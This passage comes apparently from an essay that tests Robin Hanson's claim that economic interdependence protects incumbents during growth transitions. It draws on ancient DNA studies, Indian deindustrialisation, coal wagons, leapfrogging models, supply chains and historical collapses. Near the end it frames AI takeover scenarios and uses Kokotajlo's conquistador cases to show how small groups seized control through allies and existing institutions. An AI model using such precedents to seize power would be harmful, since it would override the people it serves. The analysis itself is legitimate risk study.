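Hanson's figures for farming and industry also measure different things. The farming figure is a share of one region's later population, while the industry figure is the growth in a group's share of the world's population. If both were final shares, his upper limits would be the same, at half. If both were growth factors, the farmers would have a much larger one because they started as small groups, but part of that difference would arise only because a smaller share has more room to grow. Hanson treated all of Western Europe as the first mover, and a group that starts with 18 percent of the world's people can increase its share by a factor of 5.6 at most, while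 one that starts with a thousandth could increase it a thousandfold.

### Farming in Europe

Farming spread into Europe from Anatolia and the Aegean. The farmers there and the foragers of western Europe had lived apart for so long that they differed slightly at many places in the genome. Geneticists can therefore estimate how much of a later person's ancestry came from each group.

Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared genomes from 6 British foragers with genomes from 67 people who lived in Britain after farming arrived, around 4000 BC. The later group averaged about 74 percent Aegean farmer ancestry, and nobody in it had less than 56 percent.

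The other 26 percent probably came mostly from foragers on the continent, not in Britain. Early farmers in Spain and Portugal already had much of this forager ancestry because their ancestors had mixed with foragers as they spread along the Mediterranean. British farmers had only about 10 percent more, and most of that probably came from the continent too. The clearest sign of mixing within Britain comes from western Scotland, where two people from one cave seem to have had a forager ancestor about four generations back.

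About three-quarters of ancestry in Britain went back to Anatolia and the Aegean, which measures how much the first farmers gained. The local foragers' loss has to be measured separately, by the share of ancestry that came from people already living in Britain, which was close to zero.

In a simulation in *Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA*, central European farmers at the end of the transition get only 25 percent of their ancestry from Anatolia and the Near East, but more than 90 percent from people who arrived with farming. Most of that 90 percent comes from foragers elsewhere in western Europe whom the farmers absorbed on the way. The same population could therefore be called 25 percent or 90 percent "incoming", an unusually wide gap between the two measures. Studies of whole genomes have since put the Anatolian share much higher.

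*Social and genetic diversity in first farmers of central Europe* (Gelabert, Bickle and colleagues, 2024) reported new genomes from 250 early farmers. Those in Austria and Slovakia had 4.5 percent forager ancestry on average, and those in eastern Hungary had 11 percent. A few families had much more, including a father, son and daughter at one Hungarian settlement who had between 26 and 36 percent. The daughter's grave held many objects that were rare in the other graves there. Evidently foragers could join farming communities and their descendants could do well, but this didn't happen often.

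In *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024) found that farmers abruptly replaced the foragers in Denmark. Foragers there had looked more likely to copy farming, because it arrived more than a thousand years later than in central Europe, which gave them plenty of time to see how farmers lived. They also owned axes of a foreign type that suggest exchange with farming societies south of the Baltic. The early farmers had 10 to 35 percent forager ancestry, but little of it was Danish. Ancestry from local foragers appears in only some of the farmers, mostly several centuries after farming arrived, and amounts to less than about 10 percent.

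One man buried at Dragsholm does fit Hanson's account. He had forager ancestry, ate a farmer's diet and was buried with farmers' goods, but people like him left few descendants.

Nobody knows why farming took so long to reach Denmark. Allentoft and colleagues suggest that rich fisheries supported a dense population of foragers, who may also have been able to defend their territory. The climate may have improved for farming around the time it finally spread, but the evidence is mixed.

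Local populations survived much longer in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) studied 112 people from in and around this area who lived between 8500 and 1700 BC. Forager ancestry there stayed at around 40 to 50 percent for about 1,500 years, and people with this mixed ancestry remained a distinct population some three thousand years longer than in most of Europe. They grew some crops but relied mainly on hunting, fishing and gathering, in a landscape that didn't suit the first farmers' methods.

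Much of the farmer ancestry in the wetlands came from women. The Y chromosome passes from father to son, and all 43 men whom Olalde and colleagues could check had one typical of foragers. But the mitochondrial DNA, which comes from the mother, was of a kind associated with farmers in 50 of 71 people. Farmers' daughters most likely joined forager communities and brought some knowledge of farming with them.

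| Place | Ancestry from Anatolian or Aegean farmers | Ancestry from local foragers |
|---|---|---|
| Austria and Slovakia | about 95% | at most 4.5% |
| Eastern Hungary | about 89% | at most 11% |
| Britain | about 74% | very little, except in western Scotland |
| Denmark | 65–90% | 0 to about 10% |
| Rhine–Meuse wetlands | 50–60% | up to 40–50% |

Hanson's range of 20 to 50 percent ancestry from incoming farmers is therefore too low for most of Europe, where Olalde and colleagues put the usual figure at 70 to 100 percent. Even in the wetlands, the figure is at the top of his range or slightly above it. There were other exceptions in the east. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*, a study of 56 people from central and eastern Europe, shows continuity in the population of Ukraine's lower Dnipro valley for 4,000 years, through the whole period in which farming spread elsewhere.

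Hanson's error is understandable, because early studies relied on mitochondrial DNA, a tiny part of the genome, and some suggested that local foragers had contributed a great deal to the European population.

### Why so few foragers became farmers

Hanson wrote that locals learned the invaders' techniques fast enough to survive. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, estimated how often this happened. They simulated farming spreading across Europe at about a kilometre a year, the speed archaeologists infer from radiocarbon dates, and looked for rates of learning and intermarriage that reproduced the ancestry of 618 Neolithic people. In the simulations that matched this ancestry, farmers and foragers almost never had children together, and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming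 in any year.

If foragers had learned to farm slightly faster, the population's ancestry would have been very different. In the simplest version of the model, farmers' ancestry falls below half if a forager surrounded by farmers has about a 10 percent chance per generation of taking up farming. Foragers lived at perhaps a twentieth of farmers' density, but those who took up farming early at the frontier had as much room to multiply as the farmers did. LaPolice and colleagues therefore warn that farming could have spread mainly by migration and still left much forager ancestry in the population.

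This removes most of the evidence that copying protected Europe's foragers, and it fits better with Hanson's claim about interdependence. Foragers and farmers exchanged some goods and marriage partners, but each group produced nearly everything it needed and would have lost little else if the other had disappeared. Hanson expected independent competitors like these to displace one another easily.

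But European farmers were later displaced too, without any new growth mode. About a thousand years after farming reached Denmark, people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea replaced most of the population. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that the earlier Scandinavian farmers contributed only 3 to 18 percent of their successors' ancestry. In Britain, migrants with similar steppe ancestry, mostly from the lower Rhine and Meuse, replaced 90 to 100 percent of the farmers' ancestry after 2500 BC.

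The newcomers farmed and herded, much like the people they replaced. Possible reasons for their success include plague, violence and an earlier decline in population. Large population replacements were apparently common in prehistoric Europe, so farming may not fully explain the first one.

### Farming and herding in Africa

Speakers of Bantu languages began spreading from western Africa between 6,000 and 4,000 years ago. About 350 million people now speak a Bantu language, across much of the southern half of the continent. *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues, 2023) analyzed DNA from 1,763 people, including 1,526 Bantu speakers from 147 populations. It found that genetic diversity declines with distance from western Africa, as it would if small groups repeatedly broke away to settle new land. This supports the view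 that people moved, not just languages and techniques, although the migrants also mixed with local groups.

The share of incoming ancestry is again well above Hanson's range. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* reports that a source related to Bantu speakers contributed about 99 percent of ancestry in Angola and 97 percent in Mozambique. Sengupta, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic substructure and complex demographic history of South African Bantu speakers*, analysed more than 5,000 people and found the most local ancestry among the Tswana. The Tswana averaged 78 percent Bantu-related ancestry and 20 percent from the Khoe-San, southern Africa's earlier foragers and herders. The Tsonga averaged 98 percent Bantu-related ancestry and less than 2 percent Khoe-San.

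These figures come from living people, so they also reflect what happened after the migrations. They leave out Khoe-San communities that never joined a Bantu-speaking population. Those communities are now small and scattered, while the groups that Sengupta and colleagues studied make up over 80 percent of South Africa's population. Ancient DNA also points to large regional differences. According to *Ancient genomes reveal complex patterns of population movement, interaction, and replacement*, people with unmixed Bantu-related ancestry still lived in the western Congo and Tanzania in historical times, whereas in southern Africa the newcomers mixed noticeably with local people within centuries of arriving.

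About 2,000 years ago, shortly before the first Bantu speakers arrived in southern Africa, a fairly small group of East African herders brought livestock to the region. Local San foragers absorbed them, and the mixed population gave rise to the Khoekhoe herders. Herding spread widely without the newcomers displacing the local people, much as Hanson supposed had happened with farming.

### Indian and Chinese manufacturing

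Foragers had little trade to protect them, but India traded heavily. In the early eighteenth century it was the world's main exporter of cotton cloth, and Britain was one of its customers. By the mid-nineteenth century, India had lost its whole export market for textiles and much of its home market, mainly to Britain.

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982). His figures for India include what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh.

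| Share of world manufacturing output | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | 33% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| India | 25% | 20% | 18% | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Britain | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| Europe, including Britain | 23% | 28% | 34% | 53% | 61% | 62% |

The Asian figures are weak because nobody recorded what millions of household spinners and weavers made in 1750. Any estimate depends on assumptions about how much cloth and other goods people used. If Indian output in 1750 was a quarter lower than Bairoch thought, India's share was 20 percent rather than 25, but the direction of the trend would be the same. Maddison's estimates for all kinds of output also fall, but less steeply, with India's share of the world total dropping from about 16 percent in 1820 to 8 percent in 1913.

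A country's share of world manufacturing can fall because its own output shrinks or because output elsewhere grows. In Bairoch's figures, world manufacturing output roughly quadrupled between 1750 and 1900, so a country whose output stayed the same would have lost three-quarters of its share. China was close to this case, since its output fell by about a fifth. India's fell by about 70 percent. Economic historians call such an absolute decline deindustrialisation. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (2004), by David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson, uses much the same figures for India's share.

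Hanson compared the transitions by counting descendants, which leaves out the main kind of displacement that industry caused, the loss of markets. India's population rose from about 210 million in 1820 to 300 million in 1913, while its manufacturers were losing their markets.

### How Lancashire undercut Indian weavers

British wages were more than four times as high as Indian wages in the early eighteenth century (Broadberry and Gupta 2009, *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700–1850*). Suppose a piece of Indian cloth cost 100, with 60 for labour and 40 for cotton and everything else. At four times the wage, a British manufacturer using the same methods would have paid 240 for labour and 280 in total. To match the Indian price, the manufacturer would have had to make each piece with a quarter of the labour.

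This gave British manufacturers, but not Indian ones, a strong reason to adopt machines. The competitive advantage began to shift towards Britain in the late eighteenth century, but rising raw cotton prices delayed the change until after the Napoleonic Wars. In the example, if cotton cost the British manufacturer 20 more per piece, the manufacturer would have to cut labour to a sixth of the original amount, instead of a quarter, to match the Indian price.

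India was the incumbent in cotton textiles, and its exports to Britain helped create the smaller rival industry that displaced it. In an earlier paper, *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*, Broadberry and Gupta describe how imports of Indian cloth made its patterns and designs fashionable in Britain and so opened a market for British substitutes. *The Indian challenge and the rise of Manchester*, an essay in a Science Museum journal, likewise treats Manchester's growth as a competitive response to Indian success.

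Lancashire's cotton industry was never self-sufficient, because it had to import all its cotton. Growers in the American South, who relied on enslaved workers, eventually supplied most of it. By Hanson's reasoning, the industry's trading partners should have shared its gains, and the growers did. But Indian weavers competed with British factories, which could replace their cloth, so trading with Britain did not make Britain need them.

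Economic interdependence protects people who supply what a newcomer can't make for itself or who buy what it sells, but not people who make the same product as the newcomer at a higher cost, however much they trade. The same country can contain both groups. Indian growers of raw cotton could sell to British mills, and Indian families could buy cheaper cloth, while spinners and weavers lost their work.

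### Competition, conquest and tariffs

Britain also ruled much of India at the time, so cheaper cloth is only part of the explanation. Parliament had protected British textile producers for most of the eighteenth century by banning many Indian cottons, and it imposed heavy duties on Indian cottons in the early nineteenth. In Bengal, the East India Company used its political power to make weavers sell to it on poor terms. The colonial government then let British cloth into India at low duties.

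The timing suggests that India's deindustrialisation also had domestic causes. In *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008) find that it was greatest between about 1750 and 1860, so it began before British machines had a decisive cost advantage. They attribute much of the early decline to the breakup of the Mughal Empire and more frequent drought, which both made farming less productive. Grain became more expensive, and since textile workers spent much of their income on food, employers had to pay them more. The price of exported cloth depended on world markets, so Indian producers became less competitive even before they faced Lancashire's factories. Falling prices for British cloth accounted for more of the decline after about 1810.

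India's lost sales outside the British Empire are the best evidence that cost mattered. Britain could keep Indian cloth out of its own market and open India's to British cloth, but it could not force buyers in independent countries to prefer British cotton, and India lost those customers too. Even with fair tariffs, India would probably have lost most of its exports of cheap cloth once machines made spinning and weaving so much less expensive.

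Colonial rule seems more important in explaining what came next. *Trade and Industry*, a teaching text from the University of Delhi's Institute of Lifelong Learning, points out that handicrafts declined wherever machine industry developed, but that in India modern industry didn't adequately replace them. Most other countries with large cotton industries, including France, Russia and the United States, protected them with tariffs. Indian manufacturers began to open mechanised mills in the 1850s, but they had no government of their own that could impose tariffs to protect them. A break from British competition could give an industry time to learn, as French spinners had found during the Napoleonic blockade.

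China kept its own government but lost control of its tariffs through the treaties that followed its defeat by Britain in 1842. By Bairoch's estimates, its manufacturing output shrank much less than India's. This fits the idea that colonial rule made India's losses worse, but the two countries also differed in how much they traded and how easily foreign goods could reach inland buyers.

A newcomer that needs trading partners may therefore be able to set the terms. Britain could decide which goods India, its largest colony, taxed, and this limited both India's share of the gains and its chances of copying Britain.

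### Blacksmiths, countries and continents

Some countries industrialised early and gained a great deal on the others, but no country, let alone a single inventor, used industry to take over the world. Europe as a whole arguably did, since it made over 60 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1900 and had conquered most of the globe by 1914.

The same transition therefore supports three forecasts for AI. If AI companies are like blacksmiths, a few may get rich without becoming dominant. If they are like countries, the leading companies might come to dominate together while keeping one another in check. If one of them is like a continent, it could take over. Industrial history does not settle which comparison is right, because a company that employs millions of AI workers might legally be a firm but have a productive capacity closer to a country's.

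Hanson answered that interdependence determines the unit, which in this case was Western Europe as a bloc. But he identified the bloc by looking at who had gained, so his claim can fit almost any result. He could have narrowed the unit to Britain if Britain alone had pulled ahead, or widened it to include India if India had kept up.

Testing the claim requires deciding in advance who belongs to the interdependent bloc. In 1750, a bloc defined by trade with Britain would have included people on several continents, since Britain bought cloth from India, sugar from the Caribbean and timber from the Baltic. Predicting that interdependence would protect them all would have been wrong for Indian weavers, and badly wrong for the enslaved people who produced Caribbean sugar, because an economy can depend completely on people's work without sharing its gains with them.

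A boundary based on the ability to copy would have better predicted which countries kept up. It would have included France, Belgium and the German states, whose manufacturers could hire British mechanics and whose governments could protect new industries. It would also have included the United States and, once technical books were available in Japanese, Japan. But the ability to copy would then explain who kept up, and interdependence would add little to the explanation.

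The claim also rests on very few cases. Even if first movers' advantage were unrelated to time, three transitions would fall in descending order by chance one time in six, and four transitions one time in 24. Ancient DNA shows that in places like Britain, farmers displaced foragers almost as completely as later humans had displaced earlier ones, so those two transitions are hard to rank. The evidence therefore mainly supports a contrast between industry and the transitions before it.

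Many changes between the first farmers and the first factories could explain this contrast. People had begun to write books, live in large states and trade over long distances, and the economy doubled in fewer generations. Each of Hanson's three reasons predicts a smaller advantage for first movers in industry, so we cannot infer from the sequence of transitions how much interdependence contributed.

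Comparing regions within a single transition gives more cases and holds more factors constant. Foragers in Denmark and in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands both had contact with farmers for centuries. The Danish foragers obtained foreign axes but left little ancestry in the later population. The wetland communities took in farmers' daughters, adopted some farming and kept much of their ancestry, but the newcomers' methods also worked badly on their land. In the industrial era, France and India both traded with Britain, but France could set its own tariffs and hire away British mechanics. These are only a few comparisons, and other differences might explain each of them, but trade alone did not protect the incumbents in either pair.

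## How interdependence can weaken an incumbent

An incumbent's connections can weaken it by making it harder to change. In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that Britain was losing ground to Germany partly because Britain had industrialised first. Its factories, railways and business habits had developed to fit one another, which made them hard to change. Germany could adopt British methods without the old equipment.

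### Equipment that has to fit together

Veblen's example was Britain's small coal wagons, which he called "silly little bobtailed carriages". Most held about ten tons, while American wagons commonly held several times as much. Britain had built its terminals, sidings and shunting equipment to suit the small wagons, so anyone who wanted bigger ones would have had to alter much else as well.

Marvin Frankel developed this idea into a model in *Obsolescence and Technological Change in a Maturing Economy* (1955). In a young industry, a firm can often replace one machine without changing the others. As the industry matures, its equipment becomes more closely linked, and a better version of one part may be useless unless the firm replaces several others too.

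Suppose a system has ten parts. Each costs 10 and lasts ten years, and one wears out every year. A new design costs the same and cuts running costs by 2 a year, but only if all ten parts match. A newcomer buys the new design. The incumbent would have to scrap nine parts with between one and nine years of use left, worth about 45 in total. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent saving of 2 a year is worth 40, so the incumbent keeps the old design. It makes the same choice each time another part wears out. If the parts were independent, it would buy the new design whenever it needed a replacement and complete the change in ten years at no extra cost.

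But if the new design saved 4 a year, the savings would be worth 80, and the incumbent would scrap everything at once. Interrelated equipment therefore delays modest improvements much more than large ones. It also can't leave a single owner worse off than someone with no equipment, because the owner can always scrap the old system and start again.

That reply assumes that the same owner pays for the change and benefits from it. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian who studied the wagons in the early 1960s, thought the real obstacle was divided ownership. Collieries and coal merchants owned most of the coal wagons, while the railway companies owned the track and locomotives. Bigger wagons would have saved money mainly for the railways, but the collieries would have had to buy them and rebuild their loading equipment.

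By the 1990s the wagons were a standard example of technological backwardness. Van Vleck (1995) challenged that reputation in *Reassessing Technological Backwardness*, and Van Vleck (1997) argued in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain* that small wagons could deliver coal in small quantities close to the people who burned it. With larger wagons, merchants would have had to move more of it by horse and cart, which was expensive. Larger wagons might have made the railways cheaper to run without making delivered coal any cheaper.

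The economic historian Peter Scott replied in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999) that both halves of this defence were wrong. Few customers benefited from small deliveries, and the wagons were costly to run, with outdated brakes and lubrication. According to EH.net's entry on *path dependence*, Scott's figures imply that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent a year. Van Vleck estimated smaller savings, largely because she assumed that the regulations and wagon ownership would stay the same.

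The railways still couldn't make the change pay. They would have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the wagons, and the law required them either to carry the old ones at set rates or to compensate the owners. Scott (2001) concludes in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* that compensation made wholesale replacement financially unattractive, and that the interdependence of the system's parts ruled out gradual replacement. Modernisation came only after the government nationalised the railways and the collieries in the late 1940s.

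Britain's coal mines had a similar problem underground. Many landowners held the rights to the coal. Scott (2006) finds in *Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion* that this prevented mining companies from concentrating their workings enough to use high-capacity haulage.

These cases support Veblen's argument about slow adoption more than the claim that rivals displace interdependent incumbents. The small wagons wasted money for decades, but nobody could build a rival coal railway with bigger wagons and take the business. The cases also suggest that change is easier when one company owns all the connected parts, because it can order its departments to change together, while hundreds of interdependent companies have to agree on who pays.

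### How a follower can overtake the leader

Countries that start behind often grow faster for a related reason. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained that when a leading country replaces an old machine, it gains only the improvements made since it bought that machine. A follower's machine was already out of date when it was new, so replacing it with the best available model brings a larger gain. Followers also need the education and institutions to use advanced methods. Abramovitz called this social capability, and admitted that nobody knew how to measure it.

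Among 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979, the rank correlation between initial productivity and later growth was −0.97, so the countries that started with the lowest productivity almost always grew fastest. The pattern was much weaker over some shorter periods, and it reversed from 1938 to 1950, which included the war. In 1988, Bradford DeLong criticized another economist's use of the same data because the sample contained only countries that had become rich. A list of countries that looked promising in 1870 would also have included Argentina and Portugal, and much of the convergence disappeared when DeLong added such countries.

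Catching up also slows as the gap closes, so it doesn't explain how a follower takes the lead. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) presents a model in which the leader's own success lets the follower overtake it.

The model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers. Both make food equally well. Manufacturing becomes more productive with experience, and the experience is shared among firms in the same country but doesn't cross the border. People spend a fraction μ of their income on manufactures, where μ is more than half. Britain starts with such a large lead that it makes all the manufactures while America makes all the food. British workers then earn μ of the world's income and American workers earn the rest, so the ratio of British to American wages is

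μ/(1 − μ)

If people spend 60 percent of their income on manufactures, British workers earn 1.5 times as much as Americans. As Britain gains experience, its lead in productivity grows, which makes the arrangement more secure.

Now a new method appears that will eventually be better but that nobody has practised. Say a British worker makes 100 units with the old method and anyone would make 80 with the new one. No British firm wants it. An American firm pays two-thirds of the British wage, so it can produce a unit for less than a British firm can, even at 80. In symbols, America adopts the new method when

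new method's starting productivity ÷ Britain's productivity with the old > (1 − μ)/μ

Here that means a starting productivity above 67. American firms then gain experience and become more productive. The table continues the example, assuming British productivity with the old method has stopped rising.

| American productivity with the new method | British wage ÷ American wage | British real wage (start = 100) | American real wage (start = 100) |
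|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 1.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 93 | 112 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 85 | 128 |
| 150 | 0.67 | 85 | 191 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 101 | 227 |

British workers lose income as well as their lead, because American competition lowers the price of the goods they sell. Their income recovers only once American productivity has roughly doubled and manufactures have become very cheap. In Krugman's earlier model of innovation and imitation, by contrast, a faster-innovating partner makes its followers richer while taking a larger share of world income.

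Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for overtaking. First, the leader's wages must be much higher than the follower's. If British wages were only 10 percent higher, the new method would have to start above 91 rather than 67. Second, the new method must look worse than the old one to experienced producers, or the leader would adopt it immediately. Third, experience with the old method must help little with the new one. Fourth, the new method must eventually become much more productive.

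Firms in an established industrial district are interdependent because much practical knowledge passes by personal contact. The first British firm to switch to the new method would give up the benefit of that shared experience, and its rivals would learn from its mistakes. In the model, it would rather wait even if it knew that the new method would prevail. A government that foresaw the change could pay firms to switch, and a single large company that kept the benefits of its own learning would have more reason to switch early. *Technology and the Life Cycle of Cities* (Brezis and Krugman, 1993) applies the same reasoning to cities, where newcomers can overtake established centres after a major change in technology.

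The theory fits some historical cases but not others. Brezis and colleagues suggest that the Dutch, who led in shipping, banking and trade, left cotton spinning to the somewhat poorer English in the eighteenth century. But when America overtook Britain in the nineteenth, American wages were generally higher, because land was plentiful and workers were scarce. Lancashire is an even clearer exception, since it overtook India's cotton producers despite paying much higher wages. Low wages help a follower while a new method is still inefficient, but high wages also give a follower a reason to adopt methods that save labour.

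### Failures that spread through suppliers

In a closely connected economy, one producer's failure can also stop others that have done nothing wrong. Daron Acemoglu, Vasco Carvalho and colleagues showed in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012) that whether such failures mostly cancel out in a large economy depends on who supplies whom. Economists had long assumed that they would, because some industries have good years when others have bad ones.

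In their model, each industry buys inputs from others, and a fall in one industry's productivity raises costs for its customers, then for their customers. The effect on total output is the size of the shock multiplied by that industry's share of all sales, *v*. If industries have independent shocks with a standard deviation of σ, total output varies by

σ × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² + … + *v*ₙ²)

With 100 industries of equal weight and shocks of 10 percent to each, total output varies by only 1 percent. With 10,000 industries, it varies by 0.1 percent. But if one industry supplies so many others that it accounts for 30 percent of sales, total output varies by about 3 percent whether there are 100 industries or 10,000.

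No American industry is that dominant, but some are much more central than others, and several central industries may share a supplier. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated from American data that volatility falls no faster than 1/n^0.15, where n is the number of industries, compared with 1/n^0.5 when all industries have equal weight. Going from 100 industries to 10,000 would therefore at most halve volatility, rather than cut it to a tenth.

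The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-east Japan in March 2011 showed how a large shock spreads between firms. The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 percent of Japan's output. In *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), Carvalho and colleagues used records of trade between Japanese firms to compare those that had partners in the disaster area with those that didn't. Over the following year, sales growth was between 3 and 4 percentage points lower for firms with suppliers in the disaster area, and about 3 points lower for firms with customers there. Firms further along the chain suffered too. Carvalho and colleagues used a model to add up these effects and estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year.

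Some of the damage spread to other countries. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar (2019) found that when Japanese companies' American plants received fewer parts from Japan, their output fell by almost the same proportion. The plants had virtually no substitutes for those parts in the short run. One factory in Fukushima prefecture was the world's only source of Xirallic, a shimmering paint pigment. When it closed, Ford told its dealers to stop ordering some vehicles in certain colours.

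Half a percentage point of growth is a modest loss for one of the worst disasters in Japan's modern history, and connections between firms also helped them recover. Yasuyuki Todo, Kentaro Nakajima and Petr Matous (2015) found that firms in the disaster area resumed production sooner if they had suppliers and customers elsewhere. Toyota received similar help in 1997, after a fire destroyed the factory that made nearly all its brake-fluid valves. Around 200 companies worked together to make the valves in their own workshops, and Toyota's plants were almost back to normal in about a week.

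Rivals gained from the earthquake only briefly. Toyota was the world's largest carmaker in 2010, fell to third in 2011 after the earthquake and severe floods in Thailand, and was first again in 2012. General Motors and Volkswagen, the companies that passed it, also had long supply chains. They benefited from luck in where their suppliers were, not from self-sufficiency.

### The end of the specialised Roman economy

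Nobody repaired Rome's western trade network after it broke down in the fifth century. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins used everyday objects to measure what people lost. Potteries in southern Gaul had fired up to 30,000 vessels at a time and sold them across the western provinces, and even poor households owned well-made pots and lived under tiled roofs. In Britain, almost all of this disappeared soon after 400. Builders stopped using brick and mortar, coins went out of everyday use, and potters stopped using the wheel for nearly 300 years.

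Ward-Perkins argues that after Roman rule ended, British living standards fell below those of the pre-Roman Iron Age. Iron Age communities had made simple things well for themselves. Their Roman-era descendants bought better things from specialists, and when the specialists lost their markets, few other people still knew how to do the work. Henrich describes a similar loss of skills in Tasmania, though it took millennia there and only decades in Britain.

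In this explanation, specialisation deepened the fall but did not start it. War and invasion disrupted trade and tax collection. That left less money for the army, which made the roads and seas less safe. The system also had a few parts it couldn't replace. In 439 the Vandals, a people who had crossed from Spain ten years earlier, captured Carthage and with it the richest part of Roman North Africa. The western government lost one of its main sources of revenue, and the city of Rome lost control of much of its grain supply.

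Other historians emphasise different causes. Chris Wickham argues in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005) that demand for specialists' goods fell because taxation declined and wealthy landowners spent less, shrinking the specialists' trade. Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* (2017) emphasises epidemics and a less favourable climate. Ward-Perkins's evidence may also exaggerate ordinary people's losses, because food, unlike pots, does not survive in the ground. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005) found from skeletons that Europeans grew taller in the fifth and sixth centuries, perhaps because a smaller population had more meat and milk.

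The eastern half of the Roman empire was at least as specialised as the west, but it kept its richest provinces and much of it prospered until around 600. Specialisation alone was therefore not enough to cause a collapse.

The peoples who took over the western Roman Empire gained most of the political control of a shrinking economy, although they had no better way of producing things. Many of them tried to keep Roman taxes and administration going. A self-sufficient group may survive an economic breakdown better than its neighbours, and so gain a larger share of output without producing more than before.

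### The Late Bronze Age collapse

An earlier network in the eastern Mediterranean broke down around 1200 BC. Egypt, Cyprus, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, the palaces of Greece, and trading cities such as Ugarit on the Syrian coast had exchanged goods and letters for centuries. They all used bronze, which requires copper and tin. Most of the copper came from Cyprus, and some of the tin came from as far away as central Asia. A ship that sank off Uluburun, in southern Turkey, in about 1300 BC carried ten tons of copper and one of tin. Within a few decades of 1200 BC, the Hittite Empire had disintegrated, the Greek palaces had burned and Ugarit was in ruins.

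Eric Cline's *1177 B.C.* (2014) argues that several disasters struck close together, including drought, famine, earthquakes, rebellions and attacks by raiders now called the Sea Peoples. A kingdom might have survived any one of these, but Cline suggests that because the kingdoms relied on one another, trouble in one spread to the next until the whole system failed.

A letter from the last king of Ugarit illustrates how interdependence could weaken a state. He reported that seven enemy ships had burned some of his towns while his troops were in Hittite territory and his ships were off the coast of Lycia, to the west. His obligations to a stronger ally had left his kingdom undefended. The Hittites themselves were importing grain from Egypt to relieve a famine.

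Some researchers attribute most of the damage to a single cause. Robert Drews (1993) proposed that raiders on foot had learned to defeat the chariots that the kingdoms' armies depended on. Sturt Manning and colleagues (2023) found tree-ring evidence of an exceptional drought in central Anatolia around 1198 to 1196 BC, close to when the Hittites abandoned their capital. If drought affected the whole region, many kingdoms could have failed at the same time without one failure causing another. Manning and Bernard Knapp warned in 2016 that archaeologists can't date most of the destruction precisely enough to establish its order, which is needed to show that failure spread from one kingdom to the next.

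The aftermath fits poorly with the view that connections were the weakness. In *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), Cline himself ranks the Phoenicians, on the coast of what is now Lebanon, and the Cypriots among those who adapted best. They were among the most connected people in the region, and they expanded their trade as the great kingdoms declined. In Greece, where palace officials had directed much of the production around them, the palaces and their writing system disappeared.

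### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

In these collapses the incumbents weakened for many reasons, and the newcomers were often numerous. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for AI Impacts, which studies the long-term effects of AI, collects cases in which a few hundred people took control of societies of millions. Kokotajlo used the cases to argue that a small group can take over without having more power than everyone else combined, though he cautioned that he was not a historian and had not studied them in detail.

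Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 600 men. He soon allied with Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztec Empire had surrounded and fought for decades. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. The force that returned the next year had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local soldiers. Their allies also supplied food and carried the timbers of thirteen warships over the mountains to the lake around the city. Smallpox, which had arrived with the Europeans, killed many of the defenders.

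Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had about 40,000 soldiers nearby, but he had just fought a civil war against his brother. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes how the Spaniards used such divisions to find allies on their way to Cuzco, the capital. One of these allied peoples, the Huanca, later used records kept on knotted cords to give Spanish judges detailed accounts of the food, porters and soldiers they had provided.

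Both empires already had systems for collecting wealth from a large population, and the Spaniards took over these systems, which a few hundred men could not have built or run alone. The Aztecs had left most local rulers in place and demanded regular payments of cloth, food and precious goods. After the conquest, the Spanish Crown granted individual Spaniards the right to a community's tribute and labour, and the same local rulers often continued to collect it. In Peru, people across the empire sent gold and silver for Atahualpa's ransom because he ordered them to. The Spaniards later adapted the Inca system of compulsory labour to work the silver mines at Potosí.

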